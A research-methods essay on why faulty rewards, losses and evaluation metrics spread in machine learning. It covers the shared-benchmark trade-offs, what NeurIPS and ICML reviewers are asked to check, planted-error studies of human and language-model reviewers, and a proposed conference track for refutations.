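The model shows only that selection could produce this result. In the model, success depends almost entirely on publications, but Smaldino and McElreath accept that real careers also depend on the quality of research and the respect of colleagues. Laboratories in the model can also reduce their effort without losing statistical power, so careless laboratories make slightly more true discoveries per round than careful ones, along with far more false ones.

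### What carries over to machine learning

The model applies only if methods differ, pass from one group to another, and affect the success of the groups that use them. There is good evidence for the first two conditions in machine learning. Translation researchers had more than a hundred scores to choose from, and later authors copied the sepsis rewards and language-model losses from earlier papers and code.

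The idea that flawed objectives help their users succeed is conjecture. Nobody seems to have measured whether papers with a faulty reward or score are accepted more often, or whether the groups that write them grow faster. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) argues that publication pressure rewards bold claims and puts cautious authors at a disadvantage. This is plausible, but it concerns how authors describe their results more than how they choose objectives.

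Authors gain from a lenient measure if it favours their own method, or if scores vary so much that repeated attempts eventually produce a record. Otherwise it may not help them, because it can raise rival methods' scores too. A familiar measure has a more obvious advantage, since it saves work and avoids awkward questions. However, familiarity also helps keep sound measures in use, so it can explain why a flawed measure persists but not why it would replace a better one.

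Replication would also be less of a check than it is in the model, because replications usually keep the original objective.

### The case for sharing an imperfect measure

Research on satellite images shows how fragmented testing can become without common measures. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) audited 152 papers and found 401 different benchmarks. More than a third of the papers with usable data used none of the ten most popular benchmarks. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025.

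Even papers that used the same benchmark sometimes reported different scores for the same model. Corley and colleagues found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported a score for the same model, benchmark and general procedure. The median gap was only 0.1 points, though some of that agreement may come from authors copying each other's numbers. In 47 cases the gap was at least 5 points. On a test of mapping cashew plantations, one model scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another, and the papers didn't describe their methods fully enough to explain the difference.

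Private objectives would also be harder to check. Kim and colleagues could test several anomaly detectors at once because the field used a common score, whereas Knox and colleagues had to reconstruct each driving reward separately. Authors who design their own measure can also choose one that favors their method, even unintentionally.

Shared benchmarks also let researchers take part who couldn't afford to collect the data themselves, as Koch and colleagues point out. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that it took striking results on a widely understood benchmark to overcome the stigma around deep learning, and that without such benchmarks the change might have come many years later. Wilson also hopes that future work will use "fresh benchmarks".

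These reasons support having a common measure, but they don't justify keeping one that has been shown to be faulty. Marie and colleagues consider BLEU valid when researchers use it properly, and recommend using better scores alongside it or in its place. Reporting BLEU with a better score for a few years would keep new results comparable with older ones. Corley and colleagues suggest that authors mark every comparison figure as copied or rerun, which would at least show readers which comparisons to doubt.

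Changing an evaluation score is easy if researchers have kept their systems' outputs. Marie and colleagues could apply chrF to the 2020 contest entries without training anything, because the translations were available. A reward or loss is harder to replace, because researchers would have to retrain every earlier method on the new objective to make a fair comparison.

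## What peer reviewers are asked to check, and what they catch

An objective is hard to replace once other papers depend on it, so the best time to catch a fault is before publication. But reviewers at the large machine-learning conferences have little time, and the main review forms don't mention the reward. Experiments in medicine also suggest that a typical reviewer misses most of the errors in a manuscript.

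### What a reviewer receives

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, the best known being NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Submissions to ICLR grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026 (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025, *To Err Is Human*). NeurIPS received more than 27,000 in 2025 (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025, *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*). If each paper had three reviews and each reviewer took five papers, NeurIPS would need more than 16,200 reviewers.

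Conferences find many of these reviewers among the people who submit papers. ICML requires authors to nominate a qualified reviewer for each paper, and anyone who submits four or more papers must help run the review, according to a post on its review process (ICML, 2026). Reviewers who neglect their duties may have all their own papers rejected. This gives them a strong reason to deliver an acceptable review on time, but not to spend a week looking for a hidden fault.

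The ICML (2026) reviewer instructions allowed four weeks, from 12 February to 12 March, for a reviewer's whole batch of papers. NeurIPS allowed about the same. The ICML (2026) author instructions allow up to eight pages of main text, followed by appendices of any length. NeurIPS allows nine pages. Its *Main Track Handbook* tells reviewers that they needn't read the supplementary material (NeurIPS, 2026), and its instructions to authors call the appendix "optional reading". The weights of a reward or the rule for ending an attempt can therefore be in an appendix that reviewers don't have to read.

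Authors may also submit code, but NeurIPS doesn't vet it. The handbook warns that the code may contain security vulnerabilities and recommends running it in an isolated environment. A reviewer would have to set up this environment for each paper before comparing the reward in the code with the formula in the text.

### What the forms ask about the objective

NeurIPS reviewers rate a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality, and ICML reviewers rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality. Neither main-track form has an item about whether the reward, the loss or the evaluation score expresses what the authors want.

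ICML reviewers consider whether "the experiments [are] well-designed" and whether they test the paper's hypotheses. A reviewer could raise a faulty reward under these general questions, but would have to think of it unprompted. Both forms also allow less detailed reviews. A reviewer can choose a confidence score of 3 out of 5, whose description includes "Math/other details were not carefully checked."

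Authors at NeurIPS complete a separate checklist of 16 questions. In the NeurIPS (2026) template, the examples of experimental details are "data splits, hyperparameters, how they were chosen, type of optimizer", which don't include the reward. Another question covers whether the paper gives all the information needed to reproduce its main results. A paper that omits part of its reward, as most of the audited driving papers did, should not meet that requirement.

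A paper that fully describes a bad reward would pass a reproducibility check. The racing agent never finishes a race, but its designers could still truthfully answer yes to every reproducibility question if they printed the reward, released the code, and added error bars from ten training runs.

The NeurIPS (2026) guidelines for different types of paper do mention metrics. Reviewers may count a new metric towards a paper's originality. In "Use-Inspired" papers, which address a particular practical need, authors "should closely tie their task framing, methods, metrics, etc." to that need. Of the main-track wording, this is the closest to a check of the objective, and it would suit papers on driving or sepsis. But authors choose the category, and NeurIPS expects most papers to be in the general one.

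The NeurIPS (2026) guidelines are much more direct for the conference's second track, which covers evaluations and datasets. Reviewers of a paper on evaluation methods assess the "validity of proposed evaluation protocols or metrics". For a new dataset or reinforcement-learning environment, they consider which claims it can support and under what assumptions.

These questions apply to the paper that introduces a measure, not to later main-track papers that borrow it. Point adjustment, for example, would have needed to be checked again when later papers applied it to much longer anomalies.

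### Errors planted in medical manuscripts

Researchers can directly measure what reviewers catch by giving them a paper with known weaknesses. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, 221 of whom returned reports. On average, a reviewer commented on two of the eight. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

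The experiment also tested two popular reforms. Some reviewers didn't know who had written the paper, and some had to sign their reports. Neither reform changed the number of weaknesses they found.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger study, with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. After the reviewers had assessed a first paper, one group attended a day of training, another received a self-study package and the rest had no training. They then assessed up to two more papers over the following months. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, each paper contained nine major and five minor errors, and at least 418 reviewers assessed each one. Reviewers found an average of about 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors, roughly a third at best.

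Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies and concluded that training reviewers may slightly improve their detection of errors. It also found that emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference to how completely papers report their methods. Adding a line about rewards to a conference form might therefore achieve little by itself.

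Limited time may be part of the problem. According to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent just under two hours on each manuscript, with or without training.

Several reviewers together should catch more than one. If each has a 25% chance of finding a particular error, and their chances are independent, three reviewers will find it with probability

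1 − 0.75³ = 0.58.

If each of three reviewers independently has a 2% chance of questioning a standard objective, at least one will question it about 6% of the time. The actual rate may be lower, because reviewers who have all seen the objective in dozens of papers may overlook its fault for the same reason.

These medical results may not apply directly to machine learning, because the papers and reviewers were different and none of the planted errors was a faulty reward function. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test of human reviewers on machine-learning papers.

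### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers tested whether reviewers agree by sending a sample of submissions to two independent committees. The committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers.

To see how much disagreement that is, suppose each committee accepts 25% of papers. Two committees that chose at random would disagree on

2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5%

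of them. Disagreeing on 25% is better than chance. But it also means that each committee accepts 12.5% of the papers against the other's judgement, so half the papers that one accepts would fail with the other.

The experiments measured whether committees made consistent decisions, not whether they detected errors. If a paper used the simulated ant's reward with the contact penalty missing, both committees might accept it because neither had any reason to run the simulator, and their decisions would count as consistent. Making decisions more consistent might therefore not improve the detection of faulty objectives.

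### Language models as error checkers

Researchers have planted errors in computer-science papers, but mostly to test language models. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review*, describe an experiment by Liu and Shah in which each of 13 papers contained one technical error, and the models found seven. Tyser and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Review Systems*, measured how far a model's review score fell after they added various flaws. The score fell markedly for exaggerated claims. A reader can often recognise those from the wording, but not a flawed objective such as a reward that ranks a crash above a parked car.

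In a larger test, Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading language models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A driving paper that leaves out its discount or time step has the same kind of fault. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system may have scored high partly because it flagged a lot.

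Bianchi and colleagues audited 2,500 published machine-learning papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR, and checked for false alarms. One run of GPT-5 listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and contradictory numbers, and a second run removed doubtful ones. The system flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. For NeurIPS, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Most of the mistakes were minor, but between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one that might affect how readers interpret or use the results.

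The team then examined all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. Many of the false alarms came from unusual notation or from errors in converting the PDF to text. To estimate how much the system missed, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and it found 60%. Putting the two rates together gives a rough estimate of

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

real mistakes per paper. The estimate is rough because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The 60 papers also weren't typical, since each had at least one flag for a potentially serious mistake, and the people who checked the flags had built the system.

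All 2,500 papers had passed peer review. Reviewers may have noticed some of the mistakes but considered them too small to mention, and authors may have introduced others in the final version, after review. But some mistakes were serious. In one 2020 ICLR paper, a single invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

The audit provides much less evidence about faulty objectives. Bianchi and colleagues told the models not to comment on experimental design, so a clearly written reward for the wrong behaviour wouldn't count as an error. The system also read only the paper, so it couldn't find mismatches between the paper and its code. It could find faulty derivations. In a 2022 paper on learning from few examples, it found that the authors had justified their main objective by moving a logarithm inside an integral, which isn't valid in general. It might also have caught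 the sepsis reward whose lactate term subtracts a value from itself.

Bianchi and colleagues' system costs less than $0.50 per paper, so checking 27,000 submissions would cost less than $13,500. Conferences are cautious about using such systems, partly because submissions are confidential. Even the more permissive of the two ICML (2026) policies bars reviewers from asking a language model about a paper's strengths and weaknesses, though they can use one to understand the paper. NeurIPS planned an experiment for 2026 in which main-track reviewers could use an approved model for some of their papers, but it banned language models altogether in the evaluations track, where reviewers are most likely to judge a metric.

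### Reasons not to question an objective

Lack of time doesn't fully explain why reviewers miss these flaws, since comparing the reward for crashing a car with the reward for leaving it parked takes two short sums. A common argument is that incentives also discourage such checks. Authors get papers accepted by offering something new or beating a benchmark, and gain less from criticising an established reward. Reviewers who use the same benchmark have little reason to question it. The evidence for these claims is uneven.

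| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Novelty helps a paper get accepted | Direct, since both forms include a rating for originality |
| Benchmark gains help a paper get accepted | Indirect, from advice to reviewers and area chairs |
| A critique earns less than a new method | Anecdotes, with some counterexamples |
| Reviewers hesitate to question a benchmark they use | None, although it is plausible |

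The overall scores on both forms show how much novelty matters. "Technical flaws" are an example of grounds for a 2 out of 6, while "well-known results" are an example of grounds for a 1. By contrast, NeurIPS reminds its area chairs, who oversee the reviews and recommend decisions, that new approaches can't be expected to set benchmark records at first. The reminder suggests that some reviewers do demand records, but it doesn't show how often.

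Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about critiques is partly anecdotal. In one case, a researcher reported only on Twitter that a new training method had beaten a standard one because the standard one was badly tuned, and for no other reason. The researcher thought the field wouldn't value a paper about this. In another case, a published critique of a well-known paper received 2% as many citations as the original. However, a 2021 critique that re-evaluated results from more than 16 prominent papers on deep reinforcement learning won an award.

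NeurIPS now has a main-track category for negative results, but it holds them to a high standard of significance and originality. The result must be surprising and contradict a popular belief. A paper showing that a widely used reward favours crashing could qualify, but a careful report that a simulator's reward is missing one term might not, even if hundreds of papers used the simulator.

The claim about reviewers' own benchmarks is the weakest, because people who regularly use a benchmark are also the most likely to know its faults. For example, a Gym user noticed that the ant's contact forces were always zero. Still, conferences try to match papers with experts, so a reviewer may well have published results on the same benchmark, and criticising it would cast doubt on those results. Researchers could test this by giving a paper with a planted fault in its reward to reviewers who had used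 the benchmark and to equally qualified reviewers who hadn't, then comparing their reviews.

### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues expect some flawed papers to pass review, and propose that conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track to correct them. They argue that the largest conferences now have no good way to do this. Unlike journals, these conferences have no editorial board that can retract a paper, and they can't force authors to withdraw one. ICLR allows public comments, but few people see them and no independent expert checks them.

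Schaeffer and colleagues give as one example a formula that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 for how far a language model's output moves from its starting point when people keep only the best of several answers. Later studies relied on it to examine what happens when a model optimises a learned reward too strongly. Other researchers then showed that the formula gives a loose upper bound rather than the exact value. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no attempt to check whether the correct value would change the original results.

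Reviewers in the proposed track would judge whether a critique was rigorous, addressed something central to the original paper, improved the scientific record and mattered to the field. The criticised authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. Schaeffer and colleagues chose the track's name over "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still support a misleading conclusion, for example when a replication uses the same faulty reward as the original.

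They also answer several objections:

- Important critiques can already appear in the main track, as the award-winning one did. They reply that reviewers are often indifferent to criticism of earlier work, and some have ties to the paper under attack.
- A special track could attract petty or hostile submissions. They would rely on strict criteria and replies from the criticised authors.
- A refutation can itself be wrong. They cite one whose authors found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims, and they suggest several rounds of discussion before acceptance.

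The track would also need qualified reviewers, who are already scarce. Linking a critique to the paper it criticizes might also change less than proponents hope. Critical letters in other sciences had no detectable effect on citations, though a prominent link would be harder to miss than a letter.

The nearest thing to adoption so far is a trial at NeurIPS 2026. The conference's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) makes the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, an existing programme for replication studies, an official track. Authors must first get their paper accepted by TMLR. They can then present it at NeurIPS, but the conference proceedings won't include it.

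The scope is narrower than Schaeffer and colleagues wanted, because submissions must focus mainly on reproducibility. They must also concern papers published since 2025, so a study of only the 2017 driving rewards or the original point-adjustment paper would not qualify, though a study of recent papers that reuse them could.

The NeurIPS evaluations track may be a better fit for an audit of a faulty evaluation score. It has a category for auditing and stress-testing existing evaluations, and under its guidelines, exposing a failure counts as an original contribution. An audit of a training reward is harder to place. It could go to the main track as a negative result or to the evaluations track as an analysis of a benchmark, depending on how the authors present it.

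### The case for checking after publication

Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that better reviewing could prevent most flawed papers. In their experience, finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters takes much longer than the few weeks a reviewer has. This is especially true of faults that appear only when somebody runs the code, such as Roach's traffic-light loophole.

For shared software, checking afterwards is also more efficient. If 300 papers train on the same simulated robot and each has three reviewers, 900 reviews would have to include an inspection of the same reward code. One careful audit of the library could replace those inspections, and the auditors could run the simulator for as long as they needed. The automated audits of coding tasks already examine each task set once for everyone who uses it.

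Checking only after publication delays the discovery of faults, which can spread in the meantime. Even a prompt report may not lead to a prompt repair, as with the ant's missing contact forces. Post-publication checking also depends on somebody choosing to do it, so the problem of incentives remains.

Reviewers could catch some faults without waiting for an audit. NeurIPS already invites reviewers to ask authors three to five questions and lets authors report new results in their replies. A reviewer could use one of those questions to ask what a parked car or a random detector would score, without running any code.
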